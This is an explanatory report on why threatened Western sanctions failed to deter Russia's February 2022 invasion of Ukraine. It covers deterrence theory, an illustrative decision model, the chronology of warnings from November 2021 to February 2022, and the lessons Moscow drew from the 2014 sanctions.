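# Why the threat of sanctions did not deter Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

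## When can a threat of sanctions prevent an attack?

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, after Western governments had warned for three months that an invasion would bring unprecedented economic sanctions. The conflict had begun in 2014, when Russia seized Ukraine's Crimean peninsula and backed separatists in the eastern Donbas region, and Western governments responded with limited sanctions. When Russian forces massed on Ukraine's border in late 2021, the United States and Britain led an effort, centred on the threat of sanctions, to dissuade President Vladimir Putin from attacking. Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran of King's College London write in an article for the London Defence Conference that neither government had much hope of success.

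Bowen and Moran point out that scholars have studied how governments use sanctions during a war far more than how they threaten sanctions to prevent one. Most of the terms for discussing such threats come from older research on military threats.

### Deterring and compelling

Deterrence means persuading a state not to start something, by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Compellence means pressing a state to stop or reverse something it is already doing. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no natural counterpart to "deterrence".

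Deterring and compelling differ in who has to move first. A government that wants to deter announces what it will do and then waits. A government that wants to compel usually has to start hurting its opponent and keep going until the opponent gives way, so it needs a punishment that it can itself bear for that long. It also has to make clear how much compliance is enough. Schelling observes that "Stop where you are" is a simple demand, while "Go back" raises the question of how far. Economic pressure can still compel. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more supplies until it withdrew. The army depended entirely on those supplies, and the pressure worked.

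Bruce Jentleson, a political scientist at Duke University, applied the distinction between deterrence and compellence to Ukraine in an article for Good Authority shortly before the invasion. He wrote that deterrence tends to be easier to achieve, which was a reason to stress the sanctions early. He thought that if Russia did invade, even hard-hitting sanctions would be unlikely to make it withdraw.

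Deterrence can work by punishment, which means threatening pain after the act, or by denial, which means making the act unlikely to succeed. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) gives the air strike and naval blockade as examples of punishment, and describes denial as convincing an adversary that its campaign will fail militarily. Sanctions are almost entirely punishment, since cutting a bank off from foreign payments does not stop a column of tanks. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study, counts economic threats as a form of deterrence but classes nonmilitary threats as "largely punishment". It also reports an argument from the classic theorists that denial is more persuasive than punishment. An aggressor can see the forces in its way but has to guess whether the other side will carry out a punishment. In early 2022 denial depended on Ukraine's own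 army and the weapons that other countries sent it.

### Being believed, twice over

The state that threatens or imposes sanctions is the sender, and the state it wants to influence is the target. Credibility is how likely the target thinks the sender is to carry out the threat, so a sender that fully intends to act may still have no credibility. Biddle quotes the scholar Karl Mueller's remark that deterrence "happens in the mind of the potential aggressor".

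Threats of sanctions are particularly hard to make credible. Schelling describes deterrent threats that work like a trip-wire, where the response follows automatically once the enemy crosses the line. The sanctions threatened in 2022 were not automatic, because governments would still have to agree on them after an attack and accept the damage to their own trade. The United States led the campaign of warnings, but Western Europe had more to lose from sanctions because, as Jentleson noted, it traded nine times as much with Russia.

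Assurance is the target's belief that it will escape punishment if it holds back. People forget it more easily than credibility, but a threat cannot work without it, because the threat gives a government no reason to hold back if it expects to be punished either way. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also understands "And if you stop I won't".

### The economic measures

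Four terms come up constantly in accounts of the Russian case.

- SWIFT is the messaging network through which most banks send each other instructions for cross-border payments. A bank that loses access can still hold money, but it struggles to move money abroad.
- Blocking sanctions freeze a person's or firm's assets and forbid dealings with it. Against a large bank they are a heavier measure than removal from SWIFT, because they outlaw the transaction itself and not just the usual channel for arranging it.
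- Export controls are rules that forbid or license the sale abroad of certain goods and technology, such as advanced chips. They tend to work slowly, as stocks run down and machines wear out.
- Central-bank reserves are the foreign currency, gold and foreign securities that a country's central bank keeps in order to support the currency and pay for imports in bad times. Russia had built up more than $630 billion, by Jentleson's figure. Reserves in foreign currency usually sit in accounts and securities abroad, where another government can bar the owner from using them.

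### A simple decision rule

*When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub, 2009) sets out the standard logic of deterrence, in which the target compares the expected value of defying a threat with that of complying. The target weights each cost and benefit by how likely it thinks that outcome is. Denial reduces the benefits of defiance, and punishment raises its costs. A deterrent succeeds if it makes the expected value of defiance lower than that of compliance.

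The rule below puts that logic into a form that fits the Russian case. It is an illustration devised for this purpose, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a leader is deciding whether to attack, and let

- p be the chance of winning, as he sees it
- V be the value to him of winning
- W be the cost of the war
- S be the cost to him of the threatened sanctions
- q be the chance that the sanctions come if he attacks
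- q0 be the chance that the same sanctions come even if he does not
- L be the loss he expects from waiting.

If he attacks, he can expect pV − W − qS. If he holds back, he can expect −L − q0S. He attacks if the first is greater than the second, which rearranges to:

**pV − W − (q − q0)S > −L**

The cost W includes the cost to the attacker of holding what he has won as well as the cost of winning it, a distinction Schaub takes from the strategist Lawrence Freedman. L is included because the attacker also loses something by doing nothing. Mazarr and colleagues stress that leaders usually compare an attack with the alternatives rather than judge it on its own merits. Their example is the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan, when Soviet leaders were so worried about losing a client state that they played down the risks of invading.

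For a threat of sanctions to prevent an attack, the added cost of sanctions, (q − q0)S, must exceed pV − W + L. If V = 100, W = 20, L = 10 and S = 60, for example, 60(q − q0) must exceed 100p − 10.

A leader who is confident of victory (p = 0.9) is deterred only if the added cost of attacking exceeds 90 − 20 + 10 = 80. The sanctions cost him only 60, so he attacks even if he is certain that attacking will bring sanctions and that not attacking will avoid them.

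A leader who puts his chance of success at p = 0.4 will be deterred only if attacking brings an added cost above 40 − 20 + 10 = 30. Sanctions that would cost him 60 deter him if he is sure they will follow an attack and won't come otherwise. But suppose he thinks the same sanctions have a 50% chance of coming if he attacks (q = 0.5) and a 20% chance of coming even if he doesn't (q0 = 0.2). The added cost is then 0.3 × 60 = 18, and he attacks.

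With these numbers, a fully believed threat deters a leader only if he puts his chance of winning below 0.7. The same sanctions can therefore deter a leader who expects a hard fight but not one who expects an easy win, so arming the victim can do more to make the threat work than adding sanctions would. Jentleson made a related point when he listed additional military aid to Ukraine, then over $200 million, among the ways to increase the losses Russia could expect from an invasion.

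The result is just as sensitive to L. If the doubtful leader with p = 0.4 comes to expect a loss of 50 from waiting instead of 10, the required cost rises from 30 to 70. He now attacks even though sanctions are certain and he is more likely to fail than to succeed.

### Four ways to fail

A threat of sanctions can fail because the sanctions are too small, because the target doesn't believe they will be imposed or expects them whether or not it attacks, or because the stakes outweigh them. The table starts with a case in which the threat works, then changes it to show each type of failure, keeping V = 100, W = 20 and L = 10.

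| Case | p | S | q | q0 | Added cost of sanctions | Cost needed to deter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat works | 0.4 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 30 | No attack |
| Too small | 0.4 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 30 | Attack |
| Not believed | 0.4 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 18 | 30 | Attack |
| Expected anyway | 0.4 | 60 | 1 | 0.6 | 24 | 30 | Attack |
| Outweighed by the stakes | 0.9 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 80 | Attack |

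The four failures look the same from outside, since in each the sender threatens sanctions and the target attacks, but they call for different remedies. If the sanctions were too small, the sender should have threatened larger ones. If the target did not believe the threat, the sender should have committed itself in advance, for instance by publishing an agreed list of measures. Neither step does much to deter a target that expects sanctions whether or not it attacks, because the effect of a larger S is proportional to the gap between q and q0. If that gap is zero, no sanction is large enough, and the sender needs to make a believable promise to withhold sanctions if the target does not attack. If the stakes outweighed the sanctions, the sender needed another instrument, such as weapons for the victim or a diplomatic offer that reduced what the target would lose by waiting.

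Writers on the 2022 invasion have paid less attention to assurance than to the other three conditions. *Failing to Deter Russia's War against Ukraine* (2022), a commentary from the Berlin research institute SWP, finds that the West failed on both credibility (whether Russia believed the threats) and effect (whether the threatened actions could have created prohibitive costs). Bowen and Moran attribute the failure to the vagueness of the threat, the mild precedent of 2014, Russia's economic preparations, the early Western decision to rule out fighting for Ukraine, and Putin's own beliefs about Russia's place in the region. These reasons cover sanctions that were too small, not believed or outweighed, but not assurance. Jentleson does address it, arguing before the invasion that successful sanctions depend on assurance as well as coercion and that Russia would not simply back down without some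 reciprocal compromise.

### What the rule leaves out

Every quantity in the rule is the leader's own estimate. The rule doesn't explain how the leader arrives at these estimates, and they can be badly wrong. SWP argues that Moscow expected sanctions it could withstand and wait out, and weak resistance from the Ukrainian army. In the terms of the rule, Putin set p too high and W and S too low. Even if the sender does everything right and the sanctions really would outweigh the gains, the threat can still fail because the leader acts on his own estimates. Misperception is therefore one of the causes of the other four kinds of failure, rather than a fifth kind. Evidence about what Russia suffered after February 2022 cannot settle what its leader expected it to suffer.

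The cost S also has to fall on the person who decides whether to attack. Sanctions that impoverish a country may do little harm to its ruler if he can pass the losses on to others. Jentleson says Putin did this after 2014 by taking property from more liberal members of the elite and giving it to his inner circle.

A leader who does not weigh costs at all is a harder problem. Mazarr and colleagues reviewed 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect another country from attack, and studied four episodes in depth. They conclude that the aggressor's motivation is the first and in some ways the decisive factor, and that intensely motivated aggressors "can be impossible to deter". In most of those cases alliances, exercises or troops backed the American promise, so a threat that rests on sanctions is, if anything, less likely to deter such aggressors. But the finding does not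 show that they ignore costs. A leader with a very large V or L still weighs costs and would be deterred by a severe enough threat, even though he dismisses the threats he actually receives. An outside observer may have no way to distinguish him from a leader who has stopped weighing costs and would attack whatever the threat.

Finally, the rule describes a single moment of choice. Mazarr and colleagues find that decisions for war more often take shape over months or years, until the leadership feels that it has to act, and that participants afterwards struggle to say when they decided. Once a state has moved its army to the border, backing down brings losses of its own, so L rises as the crisis goes on. Threats can also raise L if the target reads them as proof that the sender is hostile and that the target's own position will only get worse. A sanctions threat that would have been sufficient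 before the troops moved may therefore be insufficient if made later.

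## What did Western governments threaten before February 2022?

The first warning was private. In early November 2021 President Joe Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA and a former ambassador to Russia, to tell Putin that invading Ukraine would have disastrous economic and political consequences. Putin was on the Black Sea coast and would talk only by telephone, so Burns spoke to him from an office in Moscow. According to a reconstruction of these months carried by Taipei Times in 2026, based on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders, Putin ignored the warning and complained about an American warship in the Black Sea. Burns went home expecting a war.

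### November and December 2021

Public threats soon followed. On 15 November the French and German foreign ministers warned that any new attempt to undermine Ukraine's territorial integrity "would have serious consequences", in a statement quoted in Ukrinform's *Berlin and Paris warn Moscow about consequences of aggression against Ukraine*. Ten days later Angela Merkel, the outgoing German chancellor, said further aggression against Ukraine "would carry a high price". According to Reuters' *Russian aggression against Ukraine should lead to EU sanctions* (2021), she wanted the EU to be ready with more sanctions.

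The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, went further. On 1 December, in *Remarks to the Press Following NATO Ministerial* (2021), he threatened "high-impact economic measures that we have refrained from pursuing in the past". When a journalist asked whether the United States would go as far as cutting Russia off from the global financial system, Blinken would not specify the measures. The allies had not yet agreed on them, and he said they would "flesh out the details" over the following days and weeks.

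Biden warned Putin directly against an invasion in a video call on 7 December 2021. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the call to reporters that afternoon, in Psaki and Sullivan's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021). Biden had named three consequences: strong economic measures by the United States and its European allies, more defensive equipment for Ukraine, and reinforcements for NATO's eastern members. Asked how the economic measures would differ from those of 2014, which had not made Russia give up Crimea, Sullivan replied that "things we did not do in 2014 we are prepared to do now". He gave no examples because he did not want to "telegraph our punches", but said the Russians were hearing about the types of measures "in some detail".

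Biden's own language was stronger. On 8 December, he said he had warned Putin of "economic consequences like none he's ever seen" and was "absolutely confident" Putin had got the message (*Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Prior to Departure for Kansas City*, 2021). His best-known warning came on 11 December, when he said the consequences for the Russian economy would be "devastating" if Putin moved on Ukraine (*Remarks on the Tornado Damage in Central States*, 2021).

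The other Western governments then adopted similar wording. The foreign ministers of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, met in Britain and said on 12 December that further aggression would have "massive consequences and severe cost in response" (UK government, 2021). Britain's foreign secretary, Liz Truss, added that all forms of economic sanctions were under consideration, according to The Guardian's *G7 Warns Russia Of 'Massive Costs' If Ukraine Is Invaded* (2021). The British prime minister, Boris Johnson, warned Putin by telephone on 13 December. Two days later he said publicly that if Russia were "so rash and mad" as to invade, it would face an "extremely tough package of economic sanctions", as Reuters' *Russian invasion of Ukraine would be catastrophic* (2021) reported. On 16 December the leaders of the EU's member states repeated the G7's phrase almost word for word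 and added that the response would include "restrictive measures" coordinated with partners.

After that summit, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told journalists that the EU could impose sanctions that would "extract a massive cost", and that it had done its preparatory work (EU Reporter, *Military aggression against Ukraine will have 'massive consequences'*, 2021). But Agence Europe's *EU leaders threaten Russia with sanctions if there is further aggression* noted at the time that the leaders' text gave no details of the measures. By Christmas every major Western government had threatened Russia with severe economic harm, but hardly any had said publicly what measures it would take.

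### From January to the invasion

Biden made his own warning less clear at a press conference on 19 January 2022. He said that Russia would be held accountable if it invaded, but that the allies might end up arguing over how to respond to a "minor incursion". The White House issued a clarification that evening, and the next day Biden said that any movement of assembled Russian units across the border would count as an invasion. His original remark was still accurate about the coalition, because some thirty governments had to consent to a response and they would agree more easily after a march on Kyiv than after a smaller attack.

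Later that month the threat became a little more specific. Biden suggested that he might sanction Putin personally, according to *Lose-Lose*, a chapter on the economic side of the war by Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University. President Emmanuel Macron of France also promised severe retaliation.

Johnson tried to remove the doubt about smaller attacks, though he could commit only Britain. In Kyiv on 1 February, beside Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, he promised automatic sanctions as soon as the "first Russian toe-cap" crossed the border. This was the nearest any leader came to the trip-wire that Schelling describes.

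On 18 February Daleep Singh, the White House official in charge of designing the sanctions, told reporters in Washington that leaving a large invasion unchecked would raise the question of which other countries an autocrat could bully, and that the United States would not tolerate those consequences. He also said removal from SWIFT would probably not be in the first sanctions package. Two days later Johnson told the BBC that the United States and Britain would try to stop Russian companies from using dollars and pounds.

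The threats were tested on 21 February 2022, when Putin recognised the two separatist "republics" in eastern Ukraine and ordered troops into them. The next day, Johnson told Parliament that this deployment amounted to "a renewed invasion" (*PM statement on the situation in Ukraine*, 2022). Singh called it "the beginning of an invasion", to be met with "the beginning of our response". Biden called that response a "first tranche" of sanctions. It targeted two Russian banks, some members of the elite and Russia's sales of government debt abroad. The Bloomberg reporter Nick Wadhams wrote in *Many of Biden's own aides didn't think his Russia sanctions plan would work* (2022) that the package was modest and underwhelmed both political observers and the markets.

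Western governments had a reason to start small. Once they had used up their sanctions they would have nothing left to threaten, and well over 150,000 Russian troops still surrounded Ukraine, as Biden said that day in *Remarks by President Biden Announcing Response to Russian Actions in Ukraine* (2022). But the measures of those few days were the only new sanctions Moscow saw before the main attack began on 24 February. They included a halt to Nord Stream 2, the new gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, and a first set of EU sanctions, recorded in the European Council's *Conclusions* (2022). Even together, they were much milder than the word "devastating" had suggested.

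### What they named and what they imposed

The table compares the public threats with what followed. The middle column includes doubts that became public on 24 February because they show where the allies stood when the attack began.

| Measure | Threatened in public | Doubted or ruled out in public | Imposed by the end of March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | As an option, mostly through press reports | Singh, 18 February: probably not in the first package. Biden, 24 February: Europe did not want it | In part. On 2 March the EU decided to cut off seven banks, but spared Sberbank and Gazprombank |
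| Large banks | Yes: asset freezes and limits on dollar dealings | European governments resisted drastic limits on clearing payments in euros | Largely. The US blocked VTB and several others, and barred Sberbank from its financial system without freezing its assets |
| Export controls | Yes: microchips and other advanced technology | No clear doubt, but the scope stayed open | Yes, from 24 February |
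| Nord Stream 2 | Yes, by Washington. Biden said on 7 February that an invasion would end the project | Germany long avoided a commitment | Yes. Germany suspended certification on 22 February, and the US sanctioned the pipeline company on 23 February |
| Oil and gas | No clear threat to stop Russia's exports | Yes, because of Europe's dependence and the risk to fuel prices | In part. The US banned imports on 8 March, while the EU went on buying |
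| Central-bank reserves | Not in any of the statements quoted here | Little public discussion | Yes. The allies announced the freeze on 26 February |
| Sanctions on Putin | Yes, as a possibility | Still absent from the American measures of 24 February | Yes, by the EU, Britain and the US on 25 February |

The measures against banks and the export controls matched the warnings fairly well. The largest mismatch was over the central bank. The allies froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves, by Drezner's figure, but their leaders had not mentioned this step in the preceding months. A punishment cannot deter a target that does not expect it, so on the public record the freeze added nothing to the threat. However, an explicit warning would have given Russia time to move the money.

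Oil and gas, Russia's main source of foreign income, presented the opposite problem. Stopping these exports would clearly hurt Russia, but no government with the power to stop them would commit to doing so. Wadhams observes that the measures most likely to change Putin's mind, such as a ban on energy sales or the exclusion of all Russian banks from the financial system, would also have considerably harmed Europe and the United States. Biden's chief of staff was helping to vet the main sanctions decisions for their effect on American voters before the 2022 midterm elections.

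The sanctions that remained on the public list did not look devastating to outsiders. Wadhams reports initial estimates that all the sanctions Washington had publicly raised would do less damage to Russia's economy than those of 2014. The forecasting firm Capital Economics thought new sanctions might push oil to $140 a barrel, which would have benefited Russia. These estimates did not include the reserve freeze or the departure of many Western companies after the invasion, but they are useful evidence of how large the threat looked beforehand to somebody who took it at face value.

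The Americans may have told the Kremlin more in private than their vague public statements revealed. Sullivan said in December that they were describing the types of measures to Moscow directly, and Blinken had promised to share specifics "at the appropriate time". But because the public statements were vague, Russia's leaders had to take Washington's word for what the Europeans would agree to, while European politicians were saying rather different things in public.

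### Where the message blurred

On 21 February, three days before the full-scale invasion, the EU spokesman Peter Stano said that "no decisions have been made about any new sanctions against Russia". The EU would propose, discuss and adopt measures only in response to a further violation. RUSI's *Walking the Talk*, a commentary from a London defence institute, suggests that the EU may have meant to leave Russia a way to de-escalate, but that the Kremlin may have concluded the talk of sanctions would not lead to action.

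Stano's statement tied new sanctions to a further attack, which gave Russia some assurance that it would not face them if it did not attack again. But he also made clear that the member states would still have to discuss the sanctions after an attack, which made the punishment less certain. The EU could have given the same assurance without this uncertainty if its members had approved a package in advance and announced that it would take effect only after an invasion.

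Germany was the most important source of doubt, because of the Nord Stream 2 pipeline. The $11 billion project would carry Russian gas directly to Germany under the Baltic Sea. It was complete but not yet operating, and Sullivan argued in December that this gave the West leverage, since Putin would not want to risk it by invading. That leverage depended on Germany's willingness to stop the pipeline. Early signals from Germany, according to RUSI, were that sanctions should not single the pipeline out, and Drezner writes that Chancellor Olaf Scholz "repeatedly waffled" on whether he would suspend it. When Biden stood next to Scholz in Washington on 7 February and said that an invasion would end Nord Stream 2, Scholz would not say so himself. Germany then went further than its government had been willing to say, stopping the pipeline on 22 February, before the main attack and before most other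 sanctions.

France departed from the common line more on diplomacy than on sanctions. On 19 January, the day of Biden's "minor incursion" remark, Macron told the European Parliament that it was "vital that Europe has its own dialogue with Russia". He also proposed that the EU negotiate its own security agreement with Moscow. He never withdrew the threat of retaliation, and a second channel of talks might have helped if Russia had wanted a settlement. But the speech could have encouraged a leader in Moscow who hoped to separate Europe from the United States.

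Viktor Orban, the prime minister of Hungary, was openly hostile to sanctions. After meeting Putin in early February, he called them "an unsuccessful tool" and complained that earlier rounds had damaged Hungary's economy more than Russia's. The EU needs unanimity to impose sanctions, so Hungary could have blocked them, but it did not block the measures of February and March.

Bowen and Moran, in their article for the London Defence Conference, say it is unclear whether the threats lacked detail because the allies disagreed or because they wanted to keep Moscow guessing. There is evidence of both. Sullivan openly defended secrecy as a tactic. The allies also disagreed. Wadhams reports that American officials had hoped for drastic limits on Russian banks' euro payments and had to back down when the Europeans would not agree. On 24 February Biden said that the allies would not act on SWIFT for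 the moment because Europe did not want to (Connecticut Public 2022). On these two measures, at least, the allies could not have given more detail without revealing their disagreement. Drezner adds that the allies could not easily show Moscow the coordination that did exist without giving away the sanctions they planned.

### What came with the threat

Sanctions were the centre of a wider effort to dissuade Russia. The most unusual part of that effort was the release of secret intelligence. Biden told his officials to share as much as they could with allies and to declassify some of it for the public. Each intelligence agency could check a text before its release to make sure it did not reveal a source. In the *Taipei Times* account, one European official said he would receive a classified briefing from the Americans and read the same information in the *New York Times* a few hours later.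 On 22 February, Biden said that events in Donbas were following much of the "playbook" of provocations and staged incidents that Blinken had described at the United Nations the week before.

American intelligence correctly predicted the invasion, but it did not convince the governments whose help Washington needed most. Officials in Paris and Berlin thought the troops on the border were a bluff to pressure Ukraine. Several Europeans remembered the false case for invading Iraq in 2003, and the Americans often hid the sources of their best evidence to protect them. Some at a meeting of NATO intelligence chiefs in November also feared that a strong response would provoke the attack the Americans were predicting. This scepticism probably slowed the work on sanctions, because governments that did not expect a war had little reason to settle in advance who would bear the cost of sanctions.

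The United States kept sending Ukraine what it called defensive weapons and promised more if Russia invaded, but it would not send much more beforehand. When Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, visited the Pentagon in November and asked for more and better weapons, the Americans firmly refused. They assumed that Russia would win at least the first phase of the war. Reznikov compared their attitude to that of someone who pities a neighbour with three days to live but will not pay for expensive medicine. Most of the additional military help, like the sanctions, would come only after an invasion, so it did little to make the invasion look harder while Putin was deciding.

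When asked on 8 December, Biden also ruled out putting American troops in Ukraine. Three days later a reporter asked why he had taken combat troops off the table, and he answered that they "never were on the table". His reason was that the duty to defend NATO members did not extend to Ukraine, which was not a member.

Finally, the West offered Russia talks, without indicating what they would yield. Sullivan said that if Russia de-escalated, the United States and its allies would discuss Russia's strategic concerns as well as their own, and would support negotiations over Donbas. Biden hoped to arrange meetings between Russia and at least four major NATO allies. But he did not commit to keeping Ukraine out of NATO, and Sullivan said that formal treaties had not been under discussion in the call with Putin.

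### Did the senders expect it to work?

Before the invasion, American officials agreed that the threat of sanctions was meant to deter it. Blinken said on 1 December that the purpose was "to dissuade Mr. Putin from making the wrong decision", and Sullivan said on 7 December that deterring an invasion was the "fundamental object" of American policy. The Washington Examiner's *Five times the White House said sanctions could deter Putin* collects similar statements from February. On 11 February Sullivan said that "the president believes that sanctions are intended to deter". On 20 February Blinken said on CNN that the first purpose of sanctions was to deter Russia from going to war, and that this effect would disappear once the West triggered them. On 22 February, with Russian troops already moving into Donbas, Singh said the sanctions were still meant to prevent a large-scale invasion.

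Vice President Kamala Harris was the most definite about deterrence. At the Munich Security Conference that weekend, she said the purpose of the sanctions "has always been and continues to be deterrence" and that she absolutely believed they could deter Putin. She also appeared to accept the American assessment that he had already decided to invade.

On 24 February a reporter told Biden that sanctions had clearly not been enough. "No one expected the sanctions to prevent anything from happening," he replied. His press secretary, Jen Psaki, said later that day that this was "not exactly what he meant". She said the administration did see sanctions as a deterrent, though not a foolproof one. A reporter then asked Singh whether it was fair to say that nobody had expected the sanctions to prevent anything. In the exchange quoted by National Review's *Psaki*, he answered only that the administration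 had signalled what was coming as clearly as it could.

A month later, at a NATO summit in Brussels on 24 March, another reporter told Biden that deterrence had not worked. Biden went further this time, replying that he had never claimed the sanctions would deter Putin and adding, "Sanctions never deter." Washington Free Beacon's *Biden Still Doesn't Get Deterrence*, a hostile opinion column that reproduces the exchange, asks why he had threatened them in that case.

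Much of the contradiction disappears once the purpose of a threat is separated from its expected success. Nearly all the statements from before the invasion are about purpose, while Biden's on 24 February is about expectation. A government can threaten sanctions to prevent a war while believing that the threat will probably fail, especially if it has already rejected the stronger options. Biden's claim about his own record is also narrowly defensible, because in his December remarks he predicted that Putin would "pay a terrible price", not that he would back down. "Sanctions never deter" is harder to defend. If Biden had believed it in February, Sullivan was wrong about what the president believed, and the administration had organised months of diplomacy around a tool that it thought could not deter Russia.

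The best evidence of what officials expected of sanctions is Wadhams's report for Bloomberg. More than a dozen current and former American officials, many of whom had helped assemble the response, said they had deeply doubted that sanctions would change Putin's behaviour, many of them almost from the start. They had gone ahead because Biden had ruled out troops and heavy weapons and they saw no other solid option. One person familiar with the administration's thinking acknowledged "an air of inevitability" about a full invasion but said the administration was "damn sure going to try" to counter Putin's plans.

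Anonymous officials have a motive to distance themselves from a policy that is failing in public, and the report appeared a few hours after the attack began. But that last remark was made the morning before, so it was not hindsight. A senior official who disputed the pessimists said only that the administration had been "clear-eyed" about the chance that Putin would invade, and did not claim that success had been likely. British leaders were no more hopeful by the end. On 20 February Johnson said publicly that sanctions "may not be enough to deter an irrational actor" (Al Arabiya, *UK's Johnson says Russia's Putin may not be thinking logically on Ukraine*, 2022).

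The threat was therefore a sincere attempt to deter Russia, though many of those who made it had little faith that it would work. Their doubts alone do not explain why it failed, because a government can be determined to impose sanctions while expecting the target to attack anyway.

### The other purposes

The officials could accept low expectations because they thought the effort would be useful even if Putin invaded, partly because it would unite the coalition. Sullivan said on 11 February that, whatever happened in the crisis, the most important thing was for the West to be strong, united and determined. Experts from the Treasury, the State Department and the National Security Council had discussed the measures daily with European capitals since at least early December. Bowen and Moran credit this preparation with making the rapid and robust sanctions after the invasion possible. In this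 respect the campaign succeeded, and it is hard to imagine the allies moving so quickly from refusing to touch SWIFT to freezing the central bank's reserves without it.

Officials also wanted to punish and weaken Russia. Psaki said on 24 February that Putin had chosen war and that the West could choose to "make him pay a price". Singh said that the ultimate goal was to make the invasion a strategic failure for Russia by reducing its economic and technological strength. By March Biden was presenting the sanctions as a way to compel Russia to stop the invasion. He said in Brussels that if the allies kept them up for the rest of the year, "that's what will stop him".

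Other countries were also watching, most importantly China. Wadhams reports that many senior American officials feared a soft response to Russia might encourage China to invade Taiwan. Singh's argument on 18 February about which countries an autocrat might bully next is consistent with this fear.

These other purposes had mixed effects on the threat. A government that wants to impress China or show that aggression will be punished has reason to impose sanctions even after the threat has failed to deter, which should make the threat more credible. But talk of weakening Russia can undermine the assurance that it would be spared if it did not invade. The governments that threatened Moscow in the winter of 2021 had also been sanctioning Russia for almost eight years.

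## What had Moscow learned from the sanctions of 2014?

When Biden began his warnings in 2021, Russia had been under Western sanctions since March 2014. Its leaders knew how long Western governments took to agree on sanctions and which parts of the Russian economy the sanctions did not target.

### What the West did, and when

Sanctions became the West's main means of pressure in 2014 for much the same reason as in 2021. According to *Lessons from Russia for the Future of Sanctions* (Harrell, 2015), a Washington think tank brief, American and European officials did not want to risk fighting Russia and saw no practical way to arm Ukraine well enough to win.

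The 2014 sanctions began with asset freezes and visa bans on individuals, and some of the targets were unimpressed. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister on one of the first American lists, taunted President Obama on Twitter for letting "some prankster" write it (Lindsay, 2014). The finance minister, Anton Siluanov, was less dismissive, calling the sanctions "definitely a negative" for how people saw the Russian economy (Texas Public Radio, 2014).

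The table lists the main rounds of sanctions in 2014. Most of the details come from Harrell and from *U.S. Sanctions on Russia* (2022), a survey by the US Congressional Research Service.

| Date | What Russia had done | Western response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–20 March | Sent troops into Crimea in late February and annexed it on 18 March | US and EU asset freezes and visa bans. The US also listed four tycoons and the small Bank Rossiya | Up to three weeks |
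| 23 June | Annexed Crimea | EU ban on imports from Crimea | Three months |
| 16 July | Backed separatists in Donbas since the spring and sent them weapons | US limits on longer-term credit to listed banks and energy firms | About three months |
| 30–31 July | The same | EU limits on finance and an arms embargo. EU and US bans on technology for Arctic, deepwater and shale oil | Over three months, but two weeks after the downing of MH17 |
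| 12 September | Sent hundreds of tanks and other weapons into Ukraine in July and August | US limits extended to Sberbank, and EU limits to bank loans. Both banned services for the same oil projects | Weeks |
| 19 December | Annexed Crimea | US ban on trade with and investment in Crimea | Nine months |

The West imposed small sanctions quickly but was slow to impose large ones. Shagina (2022), in *Sanctions against Russia*, argues that the delay damaged the West's credibility and may have encouraged the Kremlin to press on.

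The measures of July and September were a new kind of sanction. Russian banks and energy firms relied on Western lenders to refinance their debts, and would need about $120 billion to do so in 2015. Washington therefore forbade Americans to lend to the sanctioned firms for more than 90 days, and cut the limit for banks to 30 days in September. Overnight loans, trade payments and dollar clearing remained legal. Washington wanted the pressure to build as old debts fell due, without a sudden shock to Western markets.

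### Flight MH17

The EU's trade with Russia was worth about €369 billion a year before the sanctions, while American goods trade with Russia came to $40 billion. When Washington imposed its first credit limits on 16 July, the EU did not join.

The next day separatists in Donbas used a Russian anti-aircraft system to shoot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, killing all 298 people on board, most of them Dutch. Within two weeks the EU had agreed to restrict Russia's access to finance. Its restrictions covered Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which the United States had left out. They stopped Russian banks from selling new bonds and shares in Europe, but at first still let European banks lend to them.

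Drezner also dates the EU's greater willingness to impose sanctions to the downing of MH17. Moscow could have concluded from this either that Europe would accept economic losses after a large enough shock, or that three months of fighting in Ukraine was not a large enough shock.

### What the sanctions spared

Neither the United States nor the EU restricted Russia's gas production or its trade in oil and gas. Russia supplied about a third of Europe's natural gas and was the world's second-largest energy exporter. The ban on oil technology covered only projects that might matter years later, and Russian oil output reached a record in 2018.

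The EU also let many existing contracts continue. Italy's Eni could keep exploring for oil in the Black Sea with the Russian state company Rosneft, while the American company ExxonMobil had to abandon joint ventures with Rosneft after failing to get a waiver. Only one of Russia's 20 largest firms, the state arms exporter, faced full blocking sanctions by January 2022. A State Department official said in 2016 that Washington had not wanted to push Russia "over the economic cliff".

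### How much did they hurt?

The damage from the 2014 sanctions is hard to measure because oil prices collapsed at the same time. The price of Urals crude, Russia's main export blend, fell by almost half between June 2014 and early 2015 (Korhonen 2019). Oil and gas made up about two-thirds of Russia's goods exports and brought in half of its federal tax revenue.

Gurvich and Prilepskiy (2015), in *The impact of financial sanctions on the Russian economy*, tried to separate the effects of sanctions and cheaper oil by modelling capital flows into and out of Russia while allowing for the oil price. They found that the measures severely restricted foreign funding for firms under sanctions and also reduced foreign investment in other firms. They estimated the total effect of sanctions at about 2.4 percentage points of GDP by 2017, less than a third of the effect of cheaper oil.

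The International Monetary Fund lowered its estimates of the damage from sanctions over time. The IMF (2015) first calculated that sanctions and Russia's retaliatory ban on Western food might have cost 1 to 1.5% of GDP initially and could cost 9% over the medium term, though it warned that these model results were very uncertain. By 2019 it estimated that sanctions had slowed growth by only 0.2 percentage points a year since 2014, compared with 0.6 points for oil, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 2019/33* (2019), a Bank of Finland bulletin. Over five years, that is roughly 1% of GDP lost to sanctions and 3% to oil.

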